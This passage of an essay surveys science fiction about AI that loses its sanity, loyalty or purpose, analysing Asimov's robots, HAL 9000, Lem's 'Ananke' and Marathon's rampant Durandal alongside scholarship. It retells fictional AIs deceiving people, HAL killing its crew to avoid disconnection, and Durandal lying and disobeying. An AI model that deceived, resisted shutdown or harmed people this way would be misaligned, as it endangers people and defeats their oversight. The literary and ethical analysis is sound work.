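# How science fiction portrays AI systems that lose and regain their sanity, loyalty or purpose

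## The stories and the ideas needed to follow them

In Isaac Asimov's short story "Runaround" (1942), two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. When Speedy has not come back hours later, they find it running in circles round the pool, lurching like a drunk and reciting Gilbert and Sullivan. They had given the order casually, so Speedy's drive to obey it is weak, while a built-in drive to preserve itself keeps it away from dangerous gases near the pool. Speedy circles at the distance where the two drives balance. One of the engineers breaks the deadlock by walking out into sunlight that would soon kill him. Asimov's robots must protect human life before anything else, so Speedy comes to its senses and carries him to safety.

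Writers have told versions of this story for more than eighty years, in print, on screen and in games. In a breakdown, a machine that used to work reliably starts to act against its makers' intentions. Somebody then tries to bring it back. A restoration is the return of the machine's sanity, loyalty or purpose, whether by argument, repair, reunion or its own choice. Many of the stories end without one. Most of the machines have a directive, a standing instruction that their makers built them to obey, and the breakdown often starts with it.

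### Sanity, loyalty and purpose

A machine that has lost its sanity no longer reasons or perceives correctly. In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a US military computer and starts what he thinks is a game. The computer does not distinguish a simulated nuclear war from a real one, and it prepares to launch missiles.

A machine that has lost its loyalty may think as clearly as ever, but it serves someone else or no one. The android in *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) is one of many built to kill, but human rebels captured it and reprogrammed it to protect a boy its makers want dead.

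A machine has lost its purpose when it pursues a changed goal or has forgotten the one it had. In "The Changeling", a 1967 *Star Trek* episode, a space probe called Nomad leaves Earth to look for new life. A meteoroid damages it, it merges with an alien probe built to sterilise soil samples, and it comes back killing whatever it judges to be imperfect.

An AI that loses its sanity, loyalty or purpose may then lose another of the three. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL 9000, breaks down under contradictory orders and then turns on its crew. Whether a change counts as a loss or a recovery also depends on whose side one takes. The robot in *The Iron Giant* (1999) has forgotten that it is a weapon, and the boy who befriends it has good reason to hope it never remembers.

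Robot uprisings resemble these stories on the surface, but in a plain uprising the machines have no earlier, sounder state for anyone to restore. They understand their position and want to escape it or kill their masters, and the humans can only fight, bargain or submit. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" (from the Czech *robota*, forced labour), manufactured workers kill nearly all of humankind. The play only partly fits this description, because a scientist at the factory secretly alters the temperament of some of the robots before the revolt, which gives it a technical cause as well as a grievance. There is usually no sounder state to restore in stories about machines that carry out a directive too well, either. The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) must serve people and guard them from harm, so they forbid every activity in which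 somebody might get hurt. The mistake is in the directive, which the robots follow correctly.

### Twelve works

| Work | What is lost | Cause | Does it return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reason" (Isaac Asimov, 1941) | Sanity | A robot trusts only its own deductions and concludes that humans did not make it | No, but it does its job perfectly |
| "Runaround" (Isaac Asimov, 1942) | Sanity | A weak order and a strong drive for self-preservation balance | Yes, when a human is in danger |
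| "The Changeling" (*Star Trek*, 1967) | Purpose | Damage, then a merger with an alien probe | No; it destroys itself when the captain proves it has erred |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | Sanity, then loyalty | Contradictory orders | Yes, in the sequel, after its designer repairs it |
| *Dark Star* (1974) | Sanity | A fault sends a talking bomb a false order; an argument meant to stop it teaches it to doubt everything outside itself | Briefly; then it explodes |
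| *WarGames* (1983) | Sanity | A hacker starts a war game that the computer treats as real | Yes, once it learns from noughts and crosses that some games have no winner |
| *Terminator 2* (1991) | Loyalty | Rebels reprogramme it | No; it keeps to its new side |
| *The Iron Giant* (1999) | Purpose | A blow to the head, the film implies | Its weapons wake by reflex; a boy's plea stops it, and it chooses not to be a gun |
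| *WALL-E* (2008) | Purpose and memory | Repair with new parts leaves only the original directive, to compact rubbish | Yes, after another robot holds its hand |
| *Halo 4* (2012) | Sanity | Rampancy, the games' word for the instability of an artificial mind that grows beyond its limits | No; it sacrifices itself while partly lucid |
| *Ancillary Justice* (Ann Leckie, 2013) | Loyalty | A ruler at war with herself makes a ship's mind kill an officer it loves | No; its last surviving body turns on the ruler |
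| *The Murderbot Diaries* (Martha Wells, from 2017 into the 2020s) | Loyalty | A security android disables its governor, the part that forces it to obey | No; it protects people because it chooses to |

All twelve stories are American or British, and each is included because its author makes the mechanism clear enough to analyse. They are not a statistical sample, so the number of happy endings among them is not evidence about science fiction as a whole. The scholarship has a similar slant. Much of it comes from *AI Narratives* (2020), a collection edited by Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal and Sarah Dillon. In her review, Leah Henrickson (2020) notes that the editors confined it to the English-speaking West. Cave and Dihal (2023) later gathered visions of intelligent machines from other cultures in *Imagining AI*. The religious, literary and cinematic traditions of these cultures differ widely,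 but Cave and Dihal acknowledge that Hollywood's stories dominate perceptions well beyond the English-speaking countries.

The three machines in the table that lose only their loyalty never regain it, and the writers expect the audience to be glad about that.

### Goals, beliefs and language models

A system's goals are the outcomes it acts to bring about, and its beliefs are what it takes to be true. Asimov's "Reason" shows how a system can hold absurd beliefs and still protect the outcome its makers cared about. The robot QT-1, which runs a space station that beams solar power to Earth, decides that the station's energy converter is a god, that humans are inferior beings it has come to replace, and that Earth does not exist. When an electron storm threatens to knock the beam off target and burn whole regions, QT-1 holds it steady with more precision than the engineers could manage. Nomad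 is closer to the opposite case. It is wrong about a few facts, most importantly in mistaking the ship's captain for its creator, but it is deadly because of its goals.

Evidence can correct a machine's false belief, but it cannot by itself refute a goal, because a goal is neither true nor false. It may still show the machine that its present plan defeats the goal. When a character argues with a machine and wins, the scene makes sense only if the argument addresses whichever has gone wrong, the belief or the goal.

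AI researchers use "alignment" for the degree to which a system's behaviour fits what its developers intend, and "misalignment" for the lack of it. Misalignment covers the loss of sanity, loyalty and purpose without distinguishing between them. A system can be misaligned from its first day, whereas a breakdown requires that the machine once worked. Misalignment is also relative to a particular developer. After rebels rewrite the android in *Terminator 2*, it is very well aligned with them but badly misaligned with the network that built it.

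The AI systems that most people now talk to, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are language models, which developers train first to predict text and then to act as assistants. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model goes through a vast body of text, predicting each next fragment. An automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model so that each prediction would have been slightly better. After enough repetitions, the model can continue a recipe, a court judgment or a film script about a mad computer. In the later stages, called post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour with examples of good answers and with scores that reward some replies over others. The resulting model usually answers as one recognisable character, polite and helpful. This character is called a persona, and the same model can take on other personas if the conversation leads it to.

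### Servants, children and shadows

Scholars have mostly explained the disobedient machine through relations between people, especially servitude. For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear. For instance, the hope of a life free of work is paired with the fear of becoming redundant. The pair most relevant to stories of lost loyalty is dominance and uprising, the hope that AI will give people power over others and the fear that it will turn against them. In their scheme, control links each hope to its fear.

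Dihal takes the fear of uprising further in *Enslaved Minds*, her chapter of *AI Narratives*. She argues that people have always dreamed of a life of ease, and that those who achieved it did so by making an exploited underclass do the work. In her view, using machines for muscle power raises no great moral difficulty until they are also given minds, because if human slaves were right to rebel, intelligent machines might be too. She reads *R.U.R.*, the film *Blade Runner* (1982) and Jo Walton's *Thessaly* novels (2014 to 2016) against the history of slave revolts. In a passage that Henrickson quotes, she concludes that such stories reflect "much older accounts of intelligent people being used as tools". Brett Davidson's *Humanizing Machines and Dehumanizing Humans* draws a paradox from the same chapter, that the fictional machine is both less than human, because it is a tool, and more than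 human, because it is stronger and cleverer than its owner.

The idea is old, and people outside fiction have held it openly. Genevieve Liveley and Sam Thomas, also in *AI Narratives*, find artificial slaves in Homer. A 2018 article in The Conversation reproduces a 1950s advertisement that promised every American a personal robot slave by 1965. Kevin LaGrandeur's *The Persistent Peril of the Artificial Slave* (2012) cites a historian who described the founders of cybernetics, the post-war science of control and communication, as people who wanted mastery. LaGrandeur adds that mastery is tenuous.

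Asimov's robots obey Three Laws, which require them to protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order of priority. In *Robots, Slaves, and the Paradox of the Human Condition*, Paul Richard Blum likens these to the slave laws of the British colonies in America, which kept slavery workable by confining slaves to their place. On that view, the ending of "Runaround" looks less happy, because Speedy is rescued from its loop by the First Law, the strongest of the laws that keep it in servitude. Stories about restoring robots also have an uncomfortable precedent. According to the historian Dustin Abnet, quoted by the blog (Roughly) Daily, the most common robot story in American science fiction of the 1920s and 1930s showed white men "using their cunning, strength, and willpower to restore their authority" over robots.

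This partly explains why the AIs in the table that lose their loyalty don't regain it. If the old allegiance was bondage, restoring it would mean recapturing a runaway. An essay in the online magazine Reactor places *The Murderbot Diaries* in this tradition as a successor to *Blade Runner*, with Wells linking the question of who counts as a person to the effects of capitalism. The slavery reading explains the loss of sanity much less well, since neither Speedy nor the computer in *WarGames* has a grievance against anyone.

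Anthropologist Beth Singler's chapter in *AI Narratives*, *Artificial Intelligence and the Parent–Child Narrative*, is about a different group of stories, in which the machine is somebody's child. In her account, storytellers project particular human attributes onto machines, and with them cultural assumptions, in this case about what a child is. Her examples include *Star Trek: Insurrection* (1998) and *Tron: Legacy* (2010). Davidson reports her observation that the parents of these machines are nearly always men.

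Engineers have also compared AI to a child. In a 1950 passage quoted in *After the Machine Child*, Alan Turing suggested writing a program that imitates a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educating it. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote of "mind children" who would share their makers' goals and values.

Unlike the slavery reading, the parenthood reading gives a reason to expect the machine to return. People teach, scold and forgive a child who has gone wrong, and they do not usually see the child's return as a defeat. But this expectation assumes that a machine grows up as a child does and responds to affection. Singler studies where such assumptions come from, and that work is not evidence that they are true of any machine. The assumptions may also serve someone's interests. In an abstract for the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Future Fables Schedule for AI and Other Scientific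 Fables*, the linguist Judith Bishop calls the fiction of vulnerable, emotional AI children a potent means of instilling trust in powerful technology.

In an older essay, *Manacle-Forged Minds* (1974), John Ower compares HAL with AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), and calls each a "shadow" of its creators' shortcomings. HAL's designers gave it pride, fear and guilt, but it could check only its computations and could not observe its own symptoms. They also neglected to tell it that disconnection was reversible. AM began as three military computers in a world war. They became conscious, merged and killed everyone except five people, whom AM keeps alive to torture. AM has nothing to use its mind for, which isolates it. Ower thinks human beings escape such isolation through love, imagination and finally death. He roots all three in having a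 living body, so AM, which lacks one, cannot escape.

In his account, a better designer might have saved HAL, but nobody could restore AM. This difference is real and useful, though he bases it on two works from 1967 and 1968 and argues much of it in the language of Freud and the Fall of man.

All of these scholars explain machines in terms of people, and Henrickson objects that *AI Narratives* always measures artificial minds against human ones and never deals properly with a machine's intellectual autonomy. She credits Megan Ward's chapter on Victorian fiction with a cautious attempt to avoid this comparison by suggesting that machine creativity might be distinct from human creativity and need not match it. Gabriel Recchia's closing chapter, a computational study of AI in English-language screen media, compares how machines fail in films and in reality. Recchia found the word "control"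 everywhere. On screen, control fails when circuits malfunction and robots rebel. His real example is a robot that is given the task of keeping a pancake off the floor and throws it as high as it can to keep it in the air as long as possible.

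## Conflicting orders that break a machine mind

The pancake robot had a single instruction and carried it out too literally. Many fictional machines have a different problem, which is that they have two instructions and cannot follow both. Isaac Asimov wrote a long series of stories about such conflicts, and nearly all of his robots obey the Three Laws. Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, has the engineer Gregory Powell count them off on his gloved fingers while he works out what is wrong with Speedy:

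1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, as long as this does not conflict with the First or Second Law.

### Why Speedy runs in circles

Powell explains that each Law sets up what he calls a potential in a robot's brain, a push or pull of a certain strength, and the robot does whatever the strongest potential makes it do. In most robots, the potentials follow the ranking of the Laws. If the Laws were a strict ranking, Speedy's order would outrank self-preservation, and the robot would walk into the gas and fetch the selenium, or corrode in the attempt.

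In Isaac Asimov's "Runaround", the robot Speedy is caught between an order to fetch selenium from a pool and his drive to protect himself. Powell's partner, Mike Donovan, gave the order casually, and the manufacturer has strengthened Speedy's self-preservation because the model is as expensive as a battleship. Volcanic gas near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which attacks iron. As Speedy approaches, the growing danger pushes him away more strongly, while the pull of the order stays the same.

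Asimov gives no figures, but invented ones show how this works. Suppose the order pulls the robot towards the pool with a constant strength P, and the danger pushes it away with a strength of k/d, where d is its distance from the pool and k is how strongly it reacts to the gas. The two balance when P = k/d, or d = k/P. If P is 3 and k is 900, with distances in metres, they balance at 300 metres. At 450 metres the push is only 2, so the robot walks in. At 150 metres the push is 6, so it backs away. The drives return Speedy to 300 metres whenever it strays, but they don't resist sideways movement, so its path is a circle.

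Doubling the strength of the order, to 6, halves the distance to 150 metres. Doubling the robot's sensitivity to danger instead increases it to 600. Donovan's casual tone and the manufacturer's caution therefore both kept Speedy further from the pool. The formula's flaw is that its push grows without limit close to the pool, so no order could bring the robot all the way. Asimov's robots do walk into danger when ordered firmly enough, so in the story the push must have a maximum, and an order stronger than that would carry the robot straight through.

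The engineers cannot just repeat the order more firmly, because Speedy takes Powell's call for a game. They cannot catch it either, since it can run at sixty miles an hour and their only other robots are antiques that move at four. Donovan then suggests making the danger worse. The men have the antique robots throw jars of oxalic acid, which breaks down in the heat and gives off more carbon monoxide. Speedy leaves the pool and runs towards them, and Powell thinks they have cured it, but it goes back once the gas clears. In the invented figures, k rises to 1,800 and falls again, and Speedy moves out to 600 metres and returns to 300. Powell sees too late that by adjusting either drive they "can only change the position of balance".

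That leaves the First Law, which Powell has been reluctant to try. He walks out into the sunlight, but Speedy at first backs away and answers his plea with a line from the Gilbert and Sullivan opera *Iolanthe*. Meanwhile, the antique robot Powell rode out on, whose makers built it never to move without a rider, comes to save him and ignores his order to stop. Speedy seizes Powell and starts talking sense only when Powell shouts that he is dying. Donovan later sends Speedy to another pool with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and Speedy returns in 42 minutes.

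Balanced forces explain why Speedy circles, but not why he sings. A ball at the bottom of a bowl is also under balanced forces, and nothing is wrong with it. To explain why Speedy seems drunk, Asimov must also assume that conflict itself damages thought. Powell suggests this when he guesses that half the paths in Speedy's brain are out of order at the balance point, though he admits he is no specialist.

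The engineers cure Speedy by changing the situation it faces, not by repairing its brain. *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), which collects these stories, includes another cure of this kind. A mining robot called Dave marches its six subsidiary robots about in pointless formations whenever an emergency forces it to direct all six at once. Powell shoots one of them, and Dave, with five left to direct, recovers immediately. Dave is overloaded rather than given conflicting orders, but in both stories the breakdown lasts only as long as the demand that caused it.

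### Two machines and the First Law

Asimov published "Liar!" in 1941, ten months before "Runaround", and its robot, Herbie, does not recover. Herbie can read minds because of an unknown manufacturing fault. It tells Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, that Milton Ashe, the colleague she secretly loves, loves her too. It tells the mathematician Peter Bogert that Alfred Lanning, the director, has resigned and that Bogert will succeed him. Neither is true. Calvin discovers the lie when Ashe mentions that he is getting married.

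She then works out that Herbie has been telling each of them what they wanted to hear. The First Law forbids harm of any kind, and a robot that reads minds knows that disappointment and wounded pride hurt. When Bogert and Lanning question Herbie together, it falls silent, because either answer would hurt one of them.

Calvin, humiliated and furious, turns this against Herbie. She asks it what went wrong in its assembly. Bogert and Lanning want to know, so Herbie's silence would hurt them, but so would getting the solution from a machine after failing to find it themselves. Lanning offers to leave the room, but Herbie objects that Lanning would still know where the answer had come from. Calvin keeps repeating both halves of the dilemma, advancing on the robot until its back is to the wall. It screams and collapses. She tells the others that it is insane and will never speak again.

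Speedy could settle at a distance that half satisfied each drive, but Herbie can only tell or not tell. Staying silent doesn't help, because the First Law also forbids harm through inaction. The First Law broke Speedy's deadlock, but no higher law can break Herbie's, because both halves of its dilemma come from the First Law itself. Asimov also has to assume that Herbie treats harm as something it must never cause, rather than something to minimize. A robot that could compare the two hurts would choose the lesser one, and if they were exactly equal it could pick at random. Calvin's method depends on that rigidity, as do the logical paradoxes that later heroes use against computers.

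In "Escape!" (1945), Calvin has to protect a machine from the same fate. A rival company's thinking machine has wrecked itself working on the calculations for an interstellar engine. The rival now offers the problem to Calvin's employers, who suspect it hopes to wreck their machine too. Lanning theorizes that the solution involves somebody's death. The First Law would not allow a machine to give such an answer, but the machine also could not refuse to answer if the demand was urgent enough.

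Calvin tells her colleagues that a person in an impossible situation may retreat into delusion, drink or hysteria. She argues that robots do something similar because humans built them according to human values. The mildest dilemma disorders half of a robot's relays, which is close to what Powell guessed about Speedy, and the worst burns out every path in its brain.

Her employers' machine, the Brain, has the personality of a child, and she expects this to make it more resilient. She has her colleagues feed it the problem one sheet at a time, so that it can reject the dangerous sheet before the dilemma harms it. She also tells it beforehand that some of the material may involve people dying, and that "we don't mind".

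The Brain accepts every sheet and announces that it can build the ship. The ship it builds has no visible engine or controls and no food except beans and milk, and it takes off when Powell and Donovan go aboard. Calvin eventually discovers that anyone who makes the jump through hyperspace stops existing for a moment. The Brain had found this death in the equations, as the rival's machine had. Because Calvin had played death down, the Brain could keep calculating until it saw that this one was temporary, but the strain still drove it to play practical jokes.

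Calvin's reassurance saved the Brain, not her careful plan. Just by talking to it, she had weakened the force of the First Law, which protected the machine but also allowed it to put two men through a brief death without asking them. In "Runaround" nothing could override the First Law, but here Calvin is no longer certain when Lanning assures her that the Brain cannot break it.

### HAL's two orders

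Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, developed together and both released in 1968, treat HAL's breakdown differently.

In the film, HAL runs the spaceship *Discovery* on its way to Jupiter. Two astronauts, David Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three colleagues are in hibernation. HAL asks Bowman whether he has noticed anything odd about the mission and the secrecy around it. Moments later it reports that a component of the ship's antenna, the AE-35 unit, is about to fail. The astronauts retrieve the unit and find nothing wrong, and HAL blames human error. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting the computer, but HAL reads their lips through the window. It kills Poole outside the ship, turns off the sleepers' life support and refuses to let Bowman back in. Bowman forces his way in through an emergency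 airlock and removes HAL's modules one by one, while HAL tells him it is afraid.

A recorded briefing then plays. In it, an official named Heywood Floyd reveals that the mission is to follow up evidence of alien intelligence, and that only HAL has known this during the voyage. The film gives no further explanation of why HAL killed anyone.

Clarke's novel explains HAL's breakdown. HAL exists to gather information and report it fully, but its superiors have ordered it to hide the purpose of the mission from Bowman and Poole. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1997) quotes the central passage in *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?*, an essay that MIT Press republished as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020). In that passage, Clarke writes that a conflict "between truth, and concealment of truth" is slowly destroying HAL's integrity. HAL starts to make mistakes and, like a neurotic, would deny them. In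 Clarke's sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), HAL's designer restarts it and also concludes that the contradiction made it paranoid.

On this account, the murders also have a certain logic. If the two orders are rules about what to tell the crew, killing the crew is the only way to obey both.

| What HAL does | Tell every crew member the truth | Reveal the secret to no crew member |
|---|---|---|
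| Tells the crew the purpose of the mission | Satisfied | Broken |
| Deceives the crew | Broken | Satisfied |
| Kills all but one and deceives the survivor | Broken | Satisfied |
| Kills the whole crew | Satisfied, as there is nobody left to deceive | Satisfied, as there is nobody left to tell |

Logicians call a statement about every member of an empty group vacuously true. "Every guest has a drink" is true in a bar with no guests. HAL's solution works the same way if the rule about truth only governs how it treats whoever is aboard. If HAL's goal were for people to know the facts, killing them would defeat it.

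HAL's solution also requires that no rule forbids killing. In an early draft of the screenplay, the computer, then called Socrates, has such a rule and cites Asimov's First Law when it refuses to cut off the oxygen of people in hibernation. With that rule, HAL would have had no way to resolve its conflicting orders and might have ended up like Herbie.

But the logic of the table explains only part of what happens in the novel. Clarke's three sleepers already know the secret, so HAL does not have to deceive them and, by that logic, has nothing to gain from their deaths. It lets the air out of the ship after Bowman threatens to disconnect it and starts to wake them. HAL has no concept of sleep, and it takes disconnection for death. In another passage that Dennett quotes, it decides to protect itself with every weapon it has and then continue the mission alone. In Clarke's telling, the contradictory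 orders cause the mistakes that lead to the threat of disconnection, and HAL kills in response to that threat.

### Fear, pride or a simple mistake

Fear of disconnection explains only part of HAL's behaviour. It fits the timing of the murders well, since nobody dies until HAL has read the astronauts' lips, but it cannot explain the false alarm about the antenna, which HAL raises before anyone has thought of disconnecting it. A viewer who has only seen the film may still take fear for the whole explanation. In the dialogue reproduced in Northern Public Radio's *When Robots Attack, Who's Responsible?*, HAL tells Bowman that it is locking him out because the mission is too important for him to jeopardise and because it knows that he and Poole were planning to disconnect it. HAL does not mention having had to lie. Guarnieri (2018), in *The talking AI story since '2001*, gives HAL the same motives,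 survival and completing its mission.

Other readings start from HAL's pride. Everyone aboard believes the computer is infallible, and Guarnieri emphasises that when the astronauts catch it in an error, it refuses to admit it and blames humans. Kubrick favoured this explanation. In an interview that the critic Joseph Gelmis published in 1970, he described HAL as having an acute emotional crisis because it could not accept evidence of its own fallibility. Guarnieri argues that HAL kills because of a "bad story" it tells itself, in which the crew might compromise the mission. That story is not obviously false, since the crew were planning to disconnect the computer that ran the ship.

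Pride explains why HAL denied its mistake but not why it made it, and the mistake may need no special cause. Dennett considers HAL's infallibility the weakest point in Clarke's narrative. The H in its name stands for "heuristically", and a heuristic program saves time by examining only some of the possibilities, so it must sometimes miss the right one. Dennett quotes Alan Turing's remark that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. If so, HAL was bound to raise a false alarm eventually, and the alarm led to disaster because neither HAL nor the people around it had allowed for one.

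Szczerbakiewicz (2026), in *Daisy, Daisy, I’m Crazy*, argues that HAL reports the fault deliberately. He accepts that HAL's trouble begins with having to lie, but he thinks that keeping quiet about what it knows makes HAL lonely. When HAL asks Bowman whether he is having second thoughts about the mission, it nearly confesses its own. On this reading, it reports the fault to distract Bowman from what it has let slip. The astronauts then mistake its loyalty to the mission for a malfunction, and HAL concludes that betraying the mission would be worse than killing them.

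This fits the film, where the report directly follows the conversation about secrecy, but not the novel, where HAL raises the alarm while Poole is receiving a birthday message from his family. The trick is also strange for such a capable machine, because the astronauts can expose it just by testing the part. Szczerbakiewicz calls it desperate and does not claim that HAL is still thinking clearly.

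He also cites archival evidence, from an article by Lawrence Ratna, that Kubrick meant HAL to be mentally ill. The script reportedly included a chess error, wrong diagnoses of the ship's condition and a paranoid fear of the astronauts. Kubrick also reportedly completed and later deleted a scene that gave HAL "neurotic symptoms" and another that hinted at multiple personalities. An IBM representative had written to express concern about a "psychotic computer", and Kubrick feared losing the company's support. This evidence is second-hand, and Kubrick partly abandoned the idea. At least one trace of it may survive in the film's chess game, where HAL makes a small slip that Poole does not notice.

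Most of these explanations can be true together, but they disagree about why HAL raises the false alarm. After the alarm, pride, fear and devotion to the mission would all lead HAL to act the same way, and the film contains evidence for each. Clarke's explanation of the alarm itself seems the best of these. Kubrick placed the alarm right after a conversation about secrecy, and he had Floyd reveal the secret as soon as HAL was gone. This evidence is not conclusive, because Bowman needs to hear Floyd's briefing anyway to finish the mission.

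### Who is to blame

Asimov's engineers quickly settle who is to blame. When Speedy is too ashamed to come near him, Powell says it was not the robot's fault. He is right, because Donovan gave the order carelessly and the manufacturer had altered the balance of the Laws. Calvin is less consistent: she tells her colleagues that nothing is wrong with Herbie, "only with us", and destroys it a few minutes later.

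HAL is a harder case, because it seems to understand what it is doing. Dennett analyzes it using the legal concept of *mens rea*, or guilty mind. Murder requires a culpable state of mind, but certain purposes and beliefs can be enough, without any feelings. A cold-blooded murderer is still guilty. Dennett thinks that even Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had simple purposes and beliefs. When it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996, the credit belonged to the machine because its programmers had not found the winning moves.

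For a machine to be morally responsible, Dennett says it must also have beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires, so that it can notice and criticise what it is doing. Deep Blue shows little sign of this, but HAL does, for instance when it says that it cannot rid itself of a suspicion about the mission. Dennett therefore treats HAL as a being that could be guilty, and he goes through the excuses that a court would accept from a person.

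HAL might plead insanity. If it has states that work like emotions, directing its attention and setting its priorities, they could go wrong as human emotions do, and Dennett would then consider HAL less responsible for its actions. This defense fits Clarke's account, in which HAL cannot observe its own symptoms.

HAL might also have been indoctrinated, as a member of a cult can be. Dennett tests this by asking whether HAL can still respond to reasons and new evidence. The only sign that it cannot is its mistake about the antenna, and Dennett does not think a mistake proves much.

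The excuse Dennett develops furthest is duress. HAL believed that the astronauts were about to end its existence, and people may sometimes kill to save their own lives. Dennett points out that Bowman removes the memory units without smashing them, which makes disconnecting HAL closer to assault than to murder. But HAL may not have understood the difference, and some of the blame would then fall on the trainers who failed to explain it. This defence works better for the attacks on Poole and Bowman than for the deaths of the three sleepers, who threatened no one in the film. For those deaths, HAL would have to rely on the importance of the mission. Dennett raises that argument but leaves the jury to decide what a person would do if they believed that the mission mattered more than anything else.

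Szczerbakiewicz holds mission control responsible. He argues that people can hand tasks over to a machine but not the moral responsibility for them, and he compares the designers of such a system to parents who answer for what their children do. Dennett's remarks on Deep Blue suggest otherwise. If a machine can earn credit for a victory its makers did not plan, it is hard to see why a more sophisticated one could not earn blame for a killing. Szczerbakiewicz also weakens his case by describing HAL as self-aware and its crime as the result of ethical reasoning, because a machine that can reason its way to murder looks very much like the responsible agent Dennett describes.

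John Ower attributed HAL's breakdown to pride and blamed the designers who gave it that trait. If HAL just made a mistake, the fault lies with the people who treated the computer as infallible and did not plan for errors. If contradictory orders were the cause, whoever issued them is responsible. In Clarke's sequel novel, *2010*, Floyd himself gave the order to keep the secret, but the 1984 film version clears him and has the order come from the White House.

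## Minds damaged by their training, isolation or age

In Clarke's account, HAL would have stayed sane if nobody had ordered it to keep a secret. Other fictional machines go wrong even though all their orders are sensible, because their trainers teach them badly, they spend too long alone, or they get old. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem wrote about bad training in "Ananke" (1971), the last of his short stories about a level-headed spaceship pilot named Pirx.

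### The trainer's habits in "Ananke"

Pirx is on Mars when the *Ariel*, the first of a new class of giant freighters, comes in to land under computer control. The ship crashes, killing the crew. Pirx joins the committee investigating the crash, and its work is urgent because two more ships of the class are already on their way (summarized in Zipp, 2013).

The computer fails because it carries out so many checks during the descent, most of them barely relevant to the landing, that it becomes too slow to fly the ship. Pirx looks for an explanation among the people who prepared it, including Cornelius, a retired commander he once served under, who trained the new software. Culture.pl's *Tales of Pirx the Pilot* describes Cornelius as an incorrigible perfectionist who tormented his subordinates over insignificant details. His superiors stopped him flying when they discovered that he had an obsessive-compulsive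 personality, but the same meticulousness made him look like an ideal trainer of computers. In training, he set the computer many times more tasks than it could handle at the critical moment of a landing.

Psychiatrists also call this kind of personality anankastic, from the Greek *ananke*, necessity, which gives the story its title. People with the better-known obsessive-compulsive disorder usually find their rituals unwelcome, but someone with an anankastic personality tends to regard constant checking as the right way to work. Cornelius passes it on as good practice.

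Pirx recognises the habit because he has seen it in a man. That is a strong reason for suspicion but not proof, so he sends Cornelius a message reading "Thou Art the Man" and signs it as a member of the investigating committee. Pirx knows Cornelius has read the Edgar Allan Poe detective story of that title, in which a murderer hears his victim's corpse apparently accuse him in those words, confesses and drops dead. Cornelius accepts responsibility for the deaths and shoots himself.

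Some invented figures show how a habit the computer has had since its training can do no harm for nearly the whole voyage and then be fatal on landing. Suppose the computer can process 1,000 readings a second, and a well-trained one would need 200 in open space and 700 during a landing. If Cornelius has taught it to take every reading twice, it needs 400 in space, which it manages easily, but 1,400 on landing, so it falls behind by 400 readings every second. After ten seconds it has a backlog of 4,000, and a new reading waits four seconds to be processed.

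Kirkus Reviews writes that the computer in Lem's story "went neurotically haywire". The description fits Cornelius better than the computer he trained. A person who checks a lock five times may be doing it to relieve anxiety, but Lem's plot works even if the computer feels no anxiety and is only repeating a habit that its training rewarded.

A simulated landing might have revealed the computer's habit of checking everything, if someone had recorded how heavily the computer was loaded. But Cornelius was responsible for the training, and he would have seen this habit as a sign of success. Someone else needed to judge the result, preferably someone with a different idea of thoroughness. Having more than one ship did not protect the owners, since any computer Cornelius trained the same way would have the same flaw.

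Real machine learning can go wrong in this way, because training can reinforce patterns that the trainers never noticed. In the 2010s, Amazon abandoned an experimental program for sorting job applications. It had learned from past applications, most of them from men, to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's". Nobody had told it to prefer men, just as nobody tells Lem's computer to be obsessive. Language models pick up flaws from their training text in a similar way.

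In other stories, a machine takes on a human flaw without being taught it. In a 1968 episode of *Star Trek*, the computer M-5 is unstable because its inventor copied his own mind into it. In Lem's earlier Pirx story "Terminus", a robot damaged in a fatal spaceship accident performs eerie actions it is not aware of, as if the dead crew possessed it. Neither machine learns its behaviour through practice and correction, as the computer in "Ananke" does, so neither resembles real training as closely.

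*Two Faces of Mars*, an article on Lem's two fictional versions of the planet, traces the bleakness of "Ananke" to a short period of real scepticism about crewed spaceflight and to what the early Mariner probes seemed to show about Mars. The story's bleakness may therefore have little to do with computers.

### Durandal and the stages of rampancy

Lem's computer stays the same size and never wants anything new, whereas rampancy is a disorder of growth. The American studio Bungie introduced the idea in *Marathon* (1994), a shooting game whose players learn the story by reading computer terminals scattered through the levels. The game takes place in 2794 on the *Marathon*, a colony ship under attack by alien slavers called the Pfhor. Three AIs, Leela, Durandal and Tycho, run the ship, and the player is a security officer who follows their instructions.

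A rampant AI grows suddenly, becomes more aware of itself and changes personality. It can also alter its own programming, so it can disobey, lie to people and kill those who get in its way. The games name three stages:

1. In melancholia, the AI discovers itself and becomes depressed.
2. In anger, it lashes out indiscriminately after what it feels has been a long period of slavery.
3. In jealousy, it wants to become more human and to expand its knowledge and power.

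By the third stage the AI's mind is growing exponentially, so it has to keep moving into larger computer systems, and no move helps for long. If the mind doubles in size every month, moving it from one planet's network to a thousand equally large ones gives it about ten more months, because ten doublings multiply its size by 1,024.

Durandal's duties on the *Marathon* include opening and closing the doors. Some players infer from the terminals that a scientist named Bernhard Strauss gave it dull work to keep it in the first stage of rampancy. By the time the Pfhor attack, it has passed that stage. In a message recorded before her own systems fail, Leela calls Durandal "completely unstable" and fears that it has reached the jealousy stage. According to Fandom's *Marathon 1 terminal*, Durandal then kidnaps the player and sends them to explore the Pfhor ship for its own ends. It also stirs up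 a revolt among the S'pht, a species the Pfhor have enslaved.

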